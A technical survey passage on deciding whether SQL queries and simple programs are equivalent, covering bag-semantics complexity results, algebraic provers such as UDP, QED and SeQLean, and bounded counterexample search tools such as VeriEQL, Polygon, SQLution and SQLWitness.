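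Chaudhuri and Vardi pointed out in 1993 that much of the theory changes when duplicates count. Two conjunctive queries are then equivalent only if they are isomorphic, meaning that renaming variables and reordering conditions turns one into the other. If the stored tables contain no duplicate rows, one first deletes exact repeats of a condition. Badia and colleagues list this problem as exactly as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Computer scientists generally expect graph isomorphism to be easier than NP-complete problems, so counting duplicates probably makes equivalence easier to decide.

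Containment becomes harder to decide under bag semantics, where one query is contained in another if it never returns a row more often than the other does. Joins multiply the number of copies and unions add them, so the counts behave like polynomials. Suppose table X has x rows and table Y has y rows, and two queries return the same constant once per combination of rows. The first query takes the union of two joins of X with Y, keeping duplicates, and returns 2xy copies. The second takes the union of X joined with itself and Y joined with itself, and returns x² + y² copies. The first is contained in the second because x² + y² − 2xy = (x − y)², which is never negative.

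Two polynomials agree on all whole numbers only if they have the same coefficients, which is easy to check. Deciding whether one polynomial ever exceeds another is much harder. This question is related to Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm to tell whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, and no such algorithm exists. *Attacking Diophantus* (Konstantinidis, Li and Mogavero, 2026) recounts how other researchers used this link to prove that bag containment is undecidable for unions of conjunctive queries (1995) and for conjunctive queries with inequalities (2006).

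For plain conjunctive queries, bag containment has been an open problem for more than thirty years. Konstantinidis and colleagues (September 2026) and Badia and colleagues (October 2026) still describe it as open. Several results come close to proving it undecidable. *Bag Semantics Conjunctive Query Containment. Four Small Steps Towards Undecidability* (Marcinkowski and Orda, 2025) proves undecidability for generalised versions, such as one that applies a linear function to one of the two counts. *Bag Semantics Query Containment* (Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja, 2025) proves it for the case in which one count is multiplied by a factor slightly greater than 1.

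Other work has expanded the set of cases known to be decidable. Abo Khamis and Ngo (2019), in *Bag Query Containment and Information Theory*, give an exponential-time algorithm for cases where the containing query has a restricted shape. Konstantinidis and colleagues restrict the contained query, requiring that conditions linked through non-output variables all include the same non-output variables. Their algorithm takes at most doubly exponential time. Aref and colleagues expect that an algorithm for the general problem, if one exists, would be completely impractical.

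Grouping candidate queries requires deciding only whether they are equivalent, not whether one is contained in another. Under set semantics, a test for either problem also settles the other. Gatterbauer notes in *Principles of scalable data management* that q is contained in q′ exactly when q is equivalent to the intersection of q and q′. Under bag semantics, the intersection keeps the smaller of each tuple's two counts, which a conjunctive query cannot express in general, so this reduction does not always work.

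### Programs without loops

Equivalence is also decidable for programs without loops or recursion whose variables are integers of a fixed width, such as 32 bits. Such programs always finish and have finitely many inputs, so an algorithm could in principle compare their outputs on every input. This is rarely feasible, though. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

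A better method translates both programs into one logical formula about individual bits. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the outputs differ, and a solver searches for such an input. For example, (x + y)/2 and x + (y − x)/2 can differ in unsigned 32-bit arithmetic, although they look interchangeable when x ≤ y. If x = y = 2³¹, x + y wraps round to 0, so the first expression gives 0 and the second gives 2³¹.

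If the solver shows that the formula has no solution, the programs are equivalent on all inputs. Showing this can be slow, because deciding whether a differing input exists is NP-complete, and multiplication is known to be hard for such solvers. A line of algebra shows that (x + y)(x − y) and x² − y² agree for all 32-bit values, but a solver that works bit by bit may take a very long time to prove it.

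Equivalence is undecidable even for functions without loops if integers can be arbitrarily large, as they are in Python. A loop-free function can evaluate a polynomial, return 1 if the value is zero and return 0 otherwise. This function is equivalent to the constant function 0 if and only if the polynomial equation has no integer solution, and no algorithm can decide that for every polynomial (Hilbert's tenth problem). Equivalence is decidable if the loop-free functions only add integers, compare them and multiply them by constants.

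| Class | Equivalence | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in general | Undecidable | – |
| Relational algebra | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Conjunctive queries, sets | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Unions of conjunctive queries, sets | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Conjunctive queries with inequalities (≠), sets | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Conjunctive queries, bags | As hard as graph isomorphism | Open |
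| Unions of conjunctive queries, bags | As hard as graph isomorphism | Undecidable |
| Conjunctive queries with inequalities (≠), bags | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Loop-free programs, fixed-width integers | Decidable; finding a difference is NP-complete | – |

### Whether undecidable means useless in practice

The undecidability theorems rule out a single procedure that is right about every pair of programs, but they don't determine how often a particular tool fails on the pairs it is given, so automatic equivalence checking may still be useful. The queries in Trakhtenbrot's proof check whether a set of tables records the complete run of a computer, and a model asked about customers and orders is unlikely to write anything similar.

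Results from Ding and colleagues support this. Their tool searches for a database on which two queries give different results. They tested it on 997 query pairs derived from Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. It handled all of them and found that 271 differed. An earlier tool of the same kind supported only 716 of the pairs. It covered too little of SQL to handle the other 281. Undecidability cannot explain that gap, since the newer tool handled those pairs. An and Rigger report similar gaps in other tools, including missing support for foreign keys and for some string comparisons. But for the 726 pairs in which the newer tool found no difference, its method guarantees equivalence only for tables up to the chosen size.

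A high success rate on one benchmark may not carry over to other queries, and even short queries can be hard to compare. If a, b and c are columns of positive whole numbers of any size, a query with the condition `a*a*a + b*b*b = c*c*c` never returns a row. Proving it equivalent to a query that always returns nothing means proving a case of Fermat's Last Theorem. Queries that models write for business data will rarely contain such a condition, but they do use aggregation, negation and sorting, which lie outside the conjunctive class. Some pairs of queries with these features are still easy to settle, because undecidability means only that no algorithm can settle every pair in a class.

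A decidable problem can still be too hard to solve in practice. A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so an algorithm can in principle detect all its endless loops and decide whether it is equivalent to another such program. But a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. The useful figure for a given set of candidates is therefore the share of pairs that a tool settles within its time limit, which has to be measured on queries like those the model writes.

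## Proving that two SQL queries agree on every database

If a prover finds two SQL queries equivalent, they agree on every database that its model of SQL allows, but it may end without a verdict. It translates both queries into a formal language, without running them, and searches for a series of steps, using fixed rules, that turns one into the other. Several of the best-known SQL provers translate queries into a kind of arithmetic.

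### Queries as arithmetic

Under bag semantics, the number of copies of each possible row determines a table. *Axiomatic Foundations and Algorithms for Deciding Semantic Equivalences of SQL Queries* (Chu, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) therefore represents a query as a U-expression, a function that takes a row t and returns the number of copies of t in the query's result. Two queries are equivalent if their U-expressions have the same value for every row on every legal database.

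Let R(t) be the number of copies of t in a stored table R, and let [b] be 1 if the condition b is true and 0 if it is false. The main rules are as follows.

| SQL operation | U-expression |
|---|---|
| Selection: rows of Q that satisfy p | Q(t) × [p(t)] |
| Projection: column a of Q | Σₛ Q(s) × [s.a = t] |
| `UNION ALL` of Q₁ and Q₂ | Q₁(t) + Q₂(t) |
| Join of every row of Q₁ with every row of Q₂ | Q₁(t₁) × Q₂(t₂) |
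| `DISTINCT` | ‖Q(t)‖ |

Selection keeps a row's count or sets it to zero. Projection adds up the counts of all rows s that have the value t in column a. The sum runs over every possible row, and rows not in the table contribute zero. The double bars, called squash, turn any positive count into 1 and leave 0 unchanged.

Ordinary algebra then justifies many rewrites. For example, filtering a union gives the same result as filtering its two parts, because (Q₁ + Q₂) × [p] = Q₁ × [p] + Q₂ × [p]. Chu and colleagues prove this formally in one line. An earlier system, Q*cert, represents tables as lists, so its proof requires induction on the length of the list and takes 45 lines.

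In the running example, let O(o) be the number of copies of row o in the orders table and C(c) the number of copies of row c in the customers table. The four queries become

Plain(t) = Σₒ O(o) × [o.customer_id = t]

Distinct(t) = ‖Plain(t)‖

All(t) = Σ꜀ C(c) × [c.id = t]

In(t) = Σ꜀ C(c) × [c.id = t] × ‖Σₒ O(o) × [o.customer_id = c.id]‖

On the example database, with two orders by customer 1, one by customer 2 and none by customer 3, they have these values:

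| t | Plain | Distinct | All | In |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One database is enough to show that Plain and All differ from each other and from the other two queries, but not that Distinct and In always agree.

### Where the key constraints enter the proof

Chu and colleagues write constraints as equations too. If `id` is a primary key of the customers table, then for any two rows c and c′

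[c.id = c′.id] × C(c) × C(c′) = [c = c′] × C(c).

When c and c′ are the same row, this reduces to C(c)² = C(c), so the row occurs at most once. When they are different rows with the same id, the right-hand side is zero, so the table cannot contain both. The foreign key from orders to customers becomes

O(o) = O(o) × All(o.customer_id),

which means that every stored order has exactly one matching customer. The proof that In equals Distinct has four steps.

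1. *Substitution, with no constraint.* In the formula for In, the factor [c.id = t] is zero unless c.id equals t, so t can replace c.id inside the squash. The squashed part is then Distinct(t). It no longer depends on c and can move outside the sum, which gives In(t) = All(t) × Distinct(t).
2. *Primary key.* Squaring All(t) gives a double sum over pairs of customers c and c′ whose id is t. The key equation removes every pair in which c and c′ differ, and what remains is All(t) itself. A count that equals its own square is 0 or 1, so All(t) = ‖All(t)‖.
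3. *Algebra, with no constraint.* Since ‖x‖ × ‖y‖ = ‖x × y‖, we get In(t) = ‖All(t) × Plain(t)‖, or ‖Σₒ O(o) × All(t) × [o.customer_id = t]‖ when written out.
4. *Foreign key.* Every non-zero term of this sum has o.customer_id = t, so All(o.customer_id) can replace All(t). By the foreign-key equation, O(o) × All(o.customer_id) is just O(o). The result is ‖Σₒ O(o) × [o.customer_id = t]‖, which is Distinct(t).

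The foreign-key step also depends on the rule that every order has a customer id. SQL allows missing values in a foreign-key column. If an order has no customer id, O(o) is 1 but no customer matches, so the equation fails.

The formula from the first step, In(t) = All(t) × Distinct(t), also accounts for the earlier counterexamples. All(t) is 2 when a customer id occurs twice and 0 when an order refers to a customer who does not exist.

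### From written proofs to automatic ones

Automating such proofs took several attempts. *HoTTSQL* (2016) already treated a table as a function from rows to counts, with the counts taken from homotopy type theory, a branch of mathematical logic. It defined SQL in fewer than 300 lines of Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. It automated proofs only for conjunctive queries, so a person had to write the others.

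*Cosette* (2017), by Chu, Wang and colleagues, combines theorem proving with constraint solving. Coq checks proofs of equivalence, and a second tool, Rosette, looks for counterexamples (slides by Chu, Weitz and colleagues). Only the Rosette half is limited to databases up to a fixed size, though Gadgil and colleagues class Cosette as a whole as a bounded checker. Mohamed and colleagues note in *Verifying SQL queries* that Cosette does not support NULLs, intersection, difference, arithmetic or string operations. It also does not support foreign keys, so it could not express the proof above.

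Chu and colleagues built their own prover, UDP, to find proofs without help. It works in three stages:

- It multiplies out each U-expression until it is a sum of products.
- It applies the key and foreign-key equations repeatedly, much as the chase does for conjunctive queries.
- It looks for a way to pair the products of one query with those of the other and to rename their variables so that each pair matches.

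UDP always finds a proof when two equivalent queries are unions of conjunctive queries without constraints, under either set or bag semantics. For other equivalent queries, it may fail to find a proof. The second stage can also run forever if foreign keys form a cycle, although this did not happen in the tests.

Matching by form seriously limits what UDP can prove. For example, it cannot prove two queries equivalent when both select employees with `DEPTNO = 10`, but one also requires `DEPTNO + 5 > EMPNO` and the other requires `15 > EMPNO`. The conditions agree once DEPTNO is 10, but UDP does no arithmetic. It also treats aggregates such as `SUM` as unknown functions, and it does not support NULL or `CASE`, SQL's if-then-else. Because its algebra allows infinite tables, it cannot prove equivalences that hold only because real tables are finite.

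### Adding arithmetic

Later provers pass part of the work to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers, strings and similar data can be satisfied. SPES, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, applies rewrite rules to put each query into a standard tree shape and uses the solver to compare conditions, so it can prove that `t > 10` and `t + 10 > 20` are equivalent. It supports NULLs and aggregates. But the two trees must still have matching structures, and SPES has trouble when the two queries contain different numbers of tables, aggregates or `UNION ALL` operators.

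SPES also relies on its rewrite rules being correct, and at least one is not. *QED* (Wang, Pan and Cheung, 2024) reports that SPES turns a left join whose condition is always true into a plain join. If the right-hand table is empty, the left join returns every left-hand row padded with NULLs, but the plain join returns nothing. In the reported case, the error stopped SPES from proving a true equivalence. A wrong rule can also cause a false merge by making two different queries look the same.

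*Proving Query Equivalence Using Linear Integer Arithmetic* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents SQLSolver, a prover that handles the infinite sums directly. One example in the paper compares two queries that list column x of a table R. The first uses `UNION ALL` to combine the rows where y is at most 1,000 with the rows where y is above 1,000 and z is below 500. The second uses a single condition, `y <= 1000 OR z < 500`.

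The U-expression of the `UNION ALL` query has two sums and the `OR` query's has one, so UDP, which needs equal numbers of terms, cannot prove them equivalent. Arithmetic can, using what each possible row adds to the two `UNION ALL` sums and the `OR` sum, in that order. If the row has r copies and the right value of x, it adds (r, 0, r) when y is at most 1,000, (0, r, r) when y is larger and z is below 500, and (0, 0, 0) otherwise. Adding any number of these triples gives a triple of the form (a, b, a + b), so the two `UNION ALL` sums add up to the `OR` sum whatever the table contains.

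SQLSolver automates this kind of argument with a theory called LIA*, which extends linear arithmetic on whole numbers with unbounded sums. Known algorithms translate LIA* formulas back into ordinary linear arithmetic, which SMT solvers can decide. The example assumes that y is never NULL. If y is NULL and z = 100 in some row, both parts of the `UNION ALL` query drop that row, but the `OR` query keeps it because "unknown or true" is true.

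SQLSolver approximates nonlinear arithmetic by replacing a product of two variables with a fresh variable that can take any value, so the formula allows more cases than the queries do. If the solver still finds no difference, the queries are equivalent. But any difference it finds may exist only in the looser formula, so SQLSolver can't decide those cases. Ding and colleagues also explain in *Bound to be Complete* that SQLSolver can prove queries with `ORDER BY` equivalent only if they have the same number of `ORDER BY` clauses, with the same columns and directions, applied to equivalent subqueries.

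QED, the prover of Wang and colleagues, keeps the arithmetic of row counts but uses an SMT solver to simplify and compare expressions. It models NULLs with three-valued logic. It encodes a table with a primary key as a set of keys plus a function that gives the other columns for each key. It encodes a foreign key as a single logical statement, which avoids UDP's risk of endless rewriting.

QED is complete for one class of queries, meaning that it proves every true equivalence between them, provided that the solver can decide their conditions. The class consists of queries built from filters, projections, joins and `UNION ALL` over tables that may have primary keys. Unlike in conjunctive queries, the conditions can use any expression that the solver's theory covers. `DISTINCT`, grouping and foreign keys fall outside the class, so the running example does too. For queries outside the class,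 QED has a more general method without that guarantee.

QED also treats aggregates as unknown functions. It can prove that two sums are equal only by proving that they add up the same rows, though it can use context to do so. In one example from Wang and colleagues, two queries total y for each x, one after joining table R to table S on x and the other before the join. The first query's totals cover only rows whose x occurs in S, while the second's cover all rows, so in general they differ. But the final result of each query contains only values of x that occur in S. QED adds this fact as an assumption when it compares the totals, which lets it complete the proof. However, it cannot prove that `AVG(x)` equals `SUM(x)/COUNT(x)` for values without NULLs, because it has no definition of `AVG`.

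### What the coverage figures measure

These developers all tested their tools on query pairs from the test suite of Apache Calcite, an open-source query optimisation framework. Each pair contains a query and the version that Calcite's rewrite rules should produce, so the two ought to be equivalent.

| Prover | Calcite pairs tried | Pairs proved | Who reports the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDP | 232 | 33 or 34 | Chu and colleagues |
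| SPES | 232 | 95 | Wang and colleagues |
| SPES | 232 | 99 | Ding and colleagues |
| SQLSolver | 232 | 232 | Ding and colleagues |
| QED | 232 | 147 | Wang and colleagues |
| SPES | 444, newer version | 121 | Wang and colleagues |
| QED | 444, newer version | 299 | Wang and colleagues |
| SeQLean, without a language model | 393 | 110 | Gadgil and colleagues |

The counts do not form a ranking of the tools. UDP's count is low mostly because it lacks features and supports only 39 of the 232 pairs. Its developers give 33 proofs in their summary and 34 in their breakdown by feature, and later papers quote both. Wang and colleagues compare QED with SPES but not with SQLSolver, which had proved all 232 pairs equivalent. They also found that 23 of those pairs consist of two identical queries, and removed such pairs from the newer set. SeQLean uses a different selection of pairs and ignores duplicate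 rows.

Results also vary with the source of the queries. SQLSolver proved 114 of 127 pairs from Spark SQL, a data-processing engine, and 19 of 22 from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. QED proved 979 of 1,287 pairs from the test suite of the database CockroachDB. About two thirds of those proofs were in its complete class, compared with one third for the newer Calcite pairs.

These figures do not measure how often a prover would settle pairs of sampled candidates. The two queries in an optimiser's test case usually differ by one deliberate rewrite, and people write queries with a different mix of features. He, Zhao and colleagues examined more than 20,000 LeetCode queries for VeriEQL and found that over 30 per cent used `CASE WHEN` and more than 20 per cent used `ORDER BY`. They estimated that the tools then available supported less than 2 per cent of the queries.

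Speed is less of a problem, at least when a proof exists. QED took 0.88 seconds on average for each newer Calcite pair that it proved.

### SeQLean: proving two translations equal

The provers described so far mainly serve query optimisation. Gadgil and colleagues built SeQLean to check translations from ordinary language into SQL. A language model translates the same question twice, ideally prompted once for speed and once for readability, so that the two queries are likely to differ in structure. SeQLean then tries to prove them equivalent in Lean, a proof assistant with a large library of proved mathematics. The tests of SeQLean did not measure whether equivalent translations are likely to be correct.

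SeQLean models a table as a finite set of rows and a query as a function on such sets. Its automatic search starts with fast methods, such as simplifying both queries until they match, then moves to slower ones. The most general method turns the equivalence into the statement that a row x is in the result of query A exactly when it is in the result of query B. Selection then becomes "and", union becomes "or", and projection becomes "there is a row such that". Lean's general-purpose automation tries to prove the resulting statement.

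SeQLean defines aggregates. For example, `AVG` is a sum divided by a count, so facts about sums in Lean's library apply to it. This allows proofs that UDP and QED cannot express, such as a proof that a group's variance equals `AVG(x*x) - AVG(x)*AVG(x)`.

A user can also declare facts about the data, which SeQLean calls hypotheses. A hypothesis can be any statement about the tables that Lean can express, for example that `total = qty * price` in every order line, or that employees with the same id have the same department. It becomes an explicit condition of the theorem, so a reader can see what the proof depends on. Other checkers accept constraints from a fixed list, typically keys, foreign keys and conditions on single rows. Gadgil and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of queries that are equivalent only under some constraint, and SeQLean proved all 16. For six of the pairs, the constraint cannot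 be expressed in VeriEQL's constraint language, the richest that the researchers found in other checkers.

SeQLean can also identify which hypotheses a proof needs. Given the queries `SUM(total)` and `SUM(qty * price)` and three candidate hypotheses, it found that the proof needs `total = qty * price` but not positive quantities or unique order ids. It showed why the first hypothesis is needed by producing a database with one row, whose stored total is 1 and whose quantity times price is 0. The method drops hypotheses one at a time, so when several combinations are sufficient, it may not return the shortest.

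Because its model ignores duplicate rows, SeQLean would group the plain query on orders with the `DISTINCT` query, which is a false merge for anyone who counts rows in the result.

Gadgil and colleagues tested SeQLean on two collections of query pairs that He, Zhao and colleagues had labelled. The Calcite collection has 393 equivalent pairs and 4 non-equivalent pairs. The other collection, drawn from research papers on query equivalence, has 35 equivalent pairs and 29 non-equivalent pairs.

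| Outcome | Calcite (397 pairs) | Literature (64 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Proved by automatic search | 110 | 26 |
| Proved with a language model | 2 | 1 |
| Refuted by automatic search | 0 | 8 |
| Refuted with a language model | 0 | 7 |
| Unsupported syntax | 136 | 9 |
| Out of time | 128 | 13 |
| Search finished without a verdict | 21 | 0 |

The language model gets the query pairs that the automatic search does not settle. It proposes either a proof that the two queries agree on every database or a database on which they differ. It has up to five attempts and receives Lean's error messages after each failure. Lean checks every proposal, so a mistake by the model cannot produce a false theorem.

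The model added only three proofs, which understates what it can do. In a separate run that started from a weaker automatic search, it raised the number of proofs from 68 to 91 on Calcite and from 9 to 27 on the literature pairs. The full search evidently also finds most of the proofs the model added in that run.

On Calcite, the largest obstacle was syntax that SeQLean does not support. The second largest was time, as the automatic search was limited to 300 seconds per pair. The four different queries in the running example form six pairs, so comparing them one after another would take half an hour if every search ran to its limit.

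Gadgil and colleagues also took a few pairs from Spider2, a benchmark of large business databases. For each question, they compared two separately generated queries that had both passed a correctness check. SeQLean took about ninety seconds to prove the equivalence of a pair that reads thirty tables. These pairs resemble sampled candidates more closely than Calcite's do, but the researchers give three examples and no success rate. The differences within pairs were also slight. In the thirty-table pair, only the names of intermediate results differed.

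### The model of SQL and the SQL that runs

A checked proof shows that two formal expressions are equal. It applies to the original queries only if the expressions represent them faithfully, which no proof assistant checks. In UDP, users have to trust about 440 lines of parser, 202 lines of translation and 129 lines of axioms. They do not have to trust the much longer search program, because Lean checks its output.

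Gadgil and colleagues reduced this trusted part by deriving the laws of SeQLean's arithmetic from definitions, whereas UDP declares 39 such laws as axioms. Users must still trust SeQLean's translation from SQL text. Before parsing, for example, SeQLean deletes `IS NOT FALSE` after a condition. In a real database, `WHERE p IS NOT FALSE` keeps rows for which p is unknown, but `WHERE p` drops them. Gadgil and colleagues argue that the deletion is harmless within the part of SQL they support, but they have not proved it.

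A correct proof can fail to describe a real database. For example, SeQLean proves that the regression line of y on x, evaluated at the average of x, gives the average of y. The slope of that line is a quotient whose denominator is zero when x is constant. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the theorem covers this case, but the SQL standard makes the slope NULL. For a group with the rows (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 1, y = 4), `AVG(y)` is 3, while the regression formula returns NULL in a database that follows the standard, such as PostgreSQL.

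The same gap affects refutations. SeQLean's search for counterexamples returned 15 databases for Calcite pairs, and Lean confirmed that the two formal expressions gave different results on each one. But none of the 15 pairs was among the four that really differ. Several were sound rewrites, such as merging two levels of aggregation. Gadgil and colleagues discarded all 15 as artefacts of their model, so the table shows no refutations for Calcite.

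Gadgil and colleagues give two explanations. The translation into Lean may misrepresent some queries, and the search ignores declared keys and foreign keys, so it can return a database that the schema forbids. VeriEQL's results on the same pairs support the second explanation. It found four counterexamples with constraints, all genuine, and 23 without them, of which one was genuine. Gadgil and colleagues kept the 15 refutations on the literature pairs, 29 of which do differ, but they have not checked each refutation against the labels.

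They also argue that modelling errors of this kind do not affect the proofs, because such an error makes equivalent queries look different and so only prevents proofs. This holds for errors that introduce a difference between queries, but an error that removes a difference can make inequivalent queries look equivalent and so allow a false proof. The regression theorem is an example.

### What a missing proof says

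A prover can fail for many reasons other than a difference between the queries. UDP ran for 30 minutes without finding a proof for a pair of very long Calcite queries that are equivalent, and did the same on a rewrite known to be wrong. SeQLean's search stopped on a filter that, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (a standard result about sums of products), never removes a group. The same search finished the proof after the researchers supplied that fact.

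A prover's failure is stronger evidence that two queries differ when the prover succeeds on more of the equivalent pairs. Suppose a prover succeeds on a share c of equivalent pairs and never on pairs that differ. A failure then has probability 1 − c if the queries are equivalent and 1 if they differ, so it multiplies the odds that they differ by 1/(1 − c).

With the language model's help, SeQLean proved 112 of the 393 equivalent Calcite pairs, so c is 0.285 and a missing proof multiplies the odds that the queries differ by only 1.4. Of the 285 pairs it left unproved, only 4 differ. On the literature pairs, c is 27/35, or 0.77, and the factor is 4.4. Of the 37 unproved pairs there, 29 differ, partly because differing pairs were already common. A grouping method that treats every missing proof as a difference would therefore have separated 281 equivalent pairs on Calcite and 8 on the literature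 set. Confirming a difference requires a legal database on which the two queries return different results. VeriEQL and the newer tool by Ding and colleagues search for one directly.

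## Searching for a database on which two SQL queries differ

Trying databases one by one would eventually expose any difference between two queries, but even a table with two rows and one 32-bit column can be filled in 2⁶⁴ ways. Bounded verification instead treats the entries as unknowns and uses an SMT solver to look for values that make the queries' results differ.

### One order, then two

VeriEQL, the tool by He, Zhao and colleagues, fills each table with a fixed number of symbolic rows, whose entries are variables. Each row also has a flag that can mark it as deleted, so two symbolic rows represent every table with at most two rows. VeriEQL then writes a formula that combines four statements:

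- the database obeys the integrity constraints,
- the first query returns the result R₁,
- the second query returns the result R₂, and
- R₁ and R₂ differ.

The tool describes a query's result one operator at a time. A filter, for example, marks every row that fails its condition as deleted. If the solver finds a solution, its values form a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the queries agree on every legal database within the limit on rows per table.

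In the running example, the plain query on the orders table and the `DISTINCT` query are equivalent up to bound 1, assuming that duplicates count and every order has its own id. At this bound, the orders table has one symbolic row, with order id o₁ and customer id c₁. If the row is deleted, both queries return nothing. Otherwise, both return c₁ once, so the formula has no solution in either case.

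With a bound of 2, there is a second row, with order id o₂ and customer id c₂. The plain query returns one customer id per row. The `DISTINCT` query returns the same ids unless they are equal, in which case it drops one copy. The results therefore differ exactly when

row 1 exists ∧ row 2 exists ∧ c₁ = c₂.

The constraints also require that o₁ ≠ o₂ and that the customers table contains c₁. One solution is o₁ = 1, o₂ = 2 and c₁ = c₂ = 1, which gives a database with two orders by customer 1.

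The verdict at bound 1 was correct, but it didn't cover customers who order twice. Every bound leaves out larger databases in the same way. Suppose a user asks for customers with at least 100 orders, and one candidate ends in `HAVING COUNT(*) >= 100` and another in `HAVING COUNT(*) > 100`. The two differ only if some customer has exactly 100 orders, so a correct check reports equivalence at every bound up to 99. A shop's real database might well contain such a customer.

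He, Zhao and colleagues tested VeriEQL on 24,455 query pairs from LeetCode, Calcite and the research literature. It settled 77 per cent of them, including pairs it found equivalent only up to a bound. The best earlier bounded verifier settled less than 2 per cent.

### Smaller formulas

The formulas grow quickly as the bound increases. For one pair of queries with 29 syntax elements in total, Ding and colleagues counted 2,916 symbols in a formula of this type at bound 1 and 18,001 at bound 3. Much of the growth comes from creating symbolic rows for every intermediate result and from comparing two lists of rows regardless of order.

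*Polygon* (Zhao, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives an example of how long this search can take. A LeetCode problem asks for each invoice's customer and the number of that customer's contacts. One submitted query joins the customers table a second time by email address, so it counts a contact twice if two customers share an address. This query agrees with the correct one when each table has one row, but can differ when each has two. VeriEQL took 132 seconds to find a difference, 121 of them in the solver.

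Zhao and colleagues' tool, Polygon, describes only part of each query's behaviour at a time. For example, joining two tables of two rows each means comparing four pairs of rows. Each pair either matches or doesn't, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. VeriEQL's formula covers them all. Polygon can instead fix one pattern, such as "only the first customer and the second contact match", and make similar choices for the other operators. The resulting formula is much smaller, and any solution to it is still a counterexample for the full queries under the tool's model of SQL.

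If there is no solution, Polygon finds a set of conflicting choices and avoids that combination from then on. It can also leave choices open and fill them in later. Together, the patterns cover all databases within the bound, so the search is faster without losing completeness. For the invoice queries, the solver took 0.02 seconds on the formula that gave the counterexample. On the benchmark of 24,455 pairs, Polygon's median time to refute a pair was 0.1 seconds.

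SQLution, the newer tool by Ding and colleagues, changes the encoding itself. It represents each query by a U-expression, the function from the earlier provers that gives the number of copies of each row. Those functions contain sums over all possible rows, which an ordinary solver formula can't express. SQLution therefore limits each table to b distinct rows, which leaves b terms in a sum over a stored table. With two distinct order rows x₁ and x₂, the plain query becomes

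Plain(t) = O(x₁) × [x₁.customer_id = t] + O(x₂) × [x₂.customer_id = t],

where O gives the number of copies of an order row. The `DISTINCT` query becomes ‖Plain(t)‖, which is 1 wherever Plain(t) is positive. The solver then only has to find a customer id t for which Plain(t) is greater than 1. Because order ids are unique, neither row can have more than one copy, so both rows must name the same customer.

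SQLution's bound counts repeated rows only once, unlike VeriEQL's. If `orders` had no unique id, storing one row twice would make the plain query and the `DISTINCT` query return different results. SQLution could find this difference at bound 1, but VeriEQL would need bound 2.

Ding and colleagues compared the three tools on 997 Spider pairs. In each pair, one query is the reference and the other is a translation of the same question by DAIL-SQL, a text-to-SQL system. These pairs resemble sampled candidates more closely than an optimiser's test cases do. The table shows how many of the 271 differing pairs each tool refuted.

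| Tool | Bound 1 | Bound 2 | Bound 3 | Bound 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLution | 191 | 257 | 265 | 269 |
| Polygon | 105 | 138 | 140 | 140 |
| VeriEQL | 70 | 79 | 81 | 81 |

Most differences show up on tiny databases, but some may remain after the number of refuted pairs levels off. SQLution, for example, did not refute the last two pairs until bound 10.

Polygon found fewer differing pairs than SQLution mostly because it supports less of SQL. Of the 131 differing pairs that Polygon missed, 109 used unsupported features, such as `INTERSECT` and `EXCEPT`. SQLution was also faster on pairs that both tools showed to differ, with a median time of 8 milliseconds against Polygon's 47.

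SQLution covers all 997 pairs, but those pairs exclude some queries that use `LIMIT`. The tool replaces `LIMIT` with a count of the rows that sort ahead of each row, which works only when no two rows tie. Ding and colleagues excluded 37 of the original 1,034 pairs as ambiguous because of possible ties. A model can easily write a query that allows ties, and a grouping method would still have to assign it to a group. SQLution also doesn't support window functions, which compute values such as ranks across rows.

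Polygon and SQLution can compare many queries at once by searching for one database that splits them into groups with different results. This is close to what an uncertainty score needs. On tasks with 100 queries each, the median time was 95 milliseconds for SQLution and 13.4 seconds for Polygon. Queries in different groups are not equivalent, but those in the same group may still differ on another database, so the search has to continue within each group.

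### Running the queries on a real database system

All three tools rely on a hand-written model of SQL, but the same query can return different results in different database systems. An and Rigger compare `AVG(age)` with `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)` for two employees aged 20 and 21. The results are 20.5 and 20 in SQLite and PostgreSQL, which discard the fraction when dividing two integers. Both results are 20.5 in MySQL and 20 in SQL Server. VeriEQL classifies the queries as equivalent, which is wrong for SQLite and PostgreSQL.

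An and Rigger's tool, SQLWitness, generates small databases, runs both queries on the user's own database system, and compares the results. It has no model of SQL operators. The main difficulty is choosing values that are likely to expose a difference. For each data type, SQLWitness starts with NULL and two arbitrary values, which are enough to cover joins on equal, unequal and missing values. It then adds the constants in the queries and, for numbers and dates, the values immediately before and after them.

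This improves the odds in the earlier example of voters in one constituency, where a random row had a 1 in 60,000 chance of separating `age >= 18` from `age > 18`. SQLWitness would draw ages from NULL, 0, 1, 17, 18 and 19. If the constituency is a text column, SQLWitness would draw constituencies from NULL, two arbitrary strings and the name in the query. A row would then have a 1 in 24 chance of holding an 18-year-old in the right constituency.

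The generator fills tables in an order that respects foreign keys, and the database system rejects any row that breaks a constraint. Tables start small and grow with each round. After every round, SQLWitness records which results (true, false or unknown) each condition in the queries has produced so far. If k rounds in a row bring no new result, it estimates the chance of another discovery as 1/(k + 2) and stops once this falls below 0.05, which happens after 19 such rounds. It then reports the pair as potentially equivalent, which doesn't guarantee that the queries agree, even on small tables.

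In tests on 26,665 pairs written for four database systems, SQLWitness processed every pair, taking 0.12 seconds on average, compared with 2.31 seconds for VeriEQL at bound 2. SQLWitness refuted more pairs than any of the four rival tools on each of the six benchmarks. Much of this advantage came from the constants. Without them, the share of pairs it refuted on BIRD fell from 51 to 16 per cent.

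In the same tests, the tools that rely on solvers sometimes returned a database on which the two queries in fact gave the same result. This happened for 0.6 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the tool and the benchmark, and most cases involved ties in sorting. Running the queries on the proposed database catches such errors.

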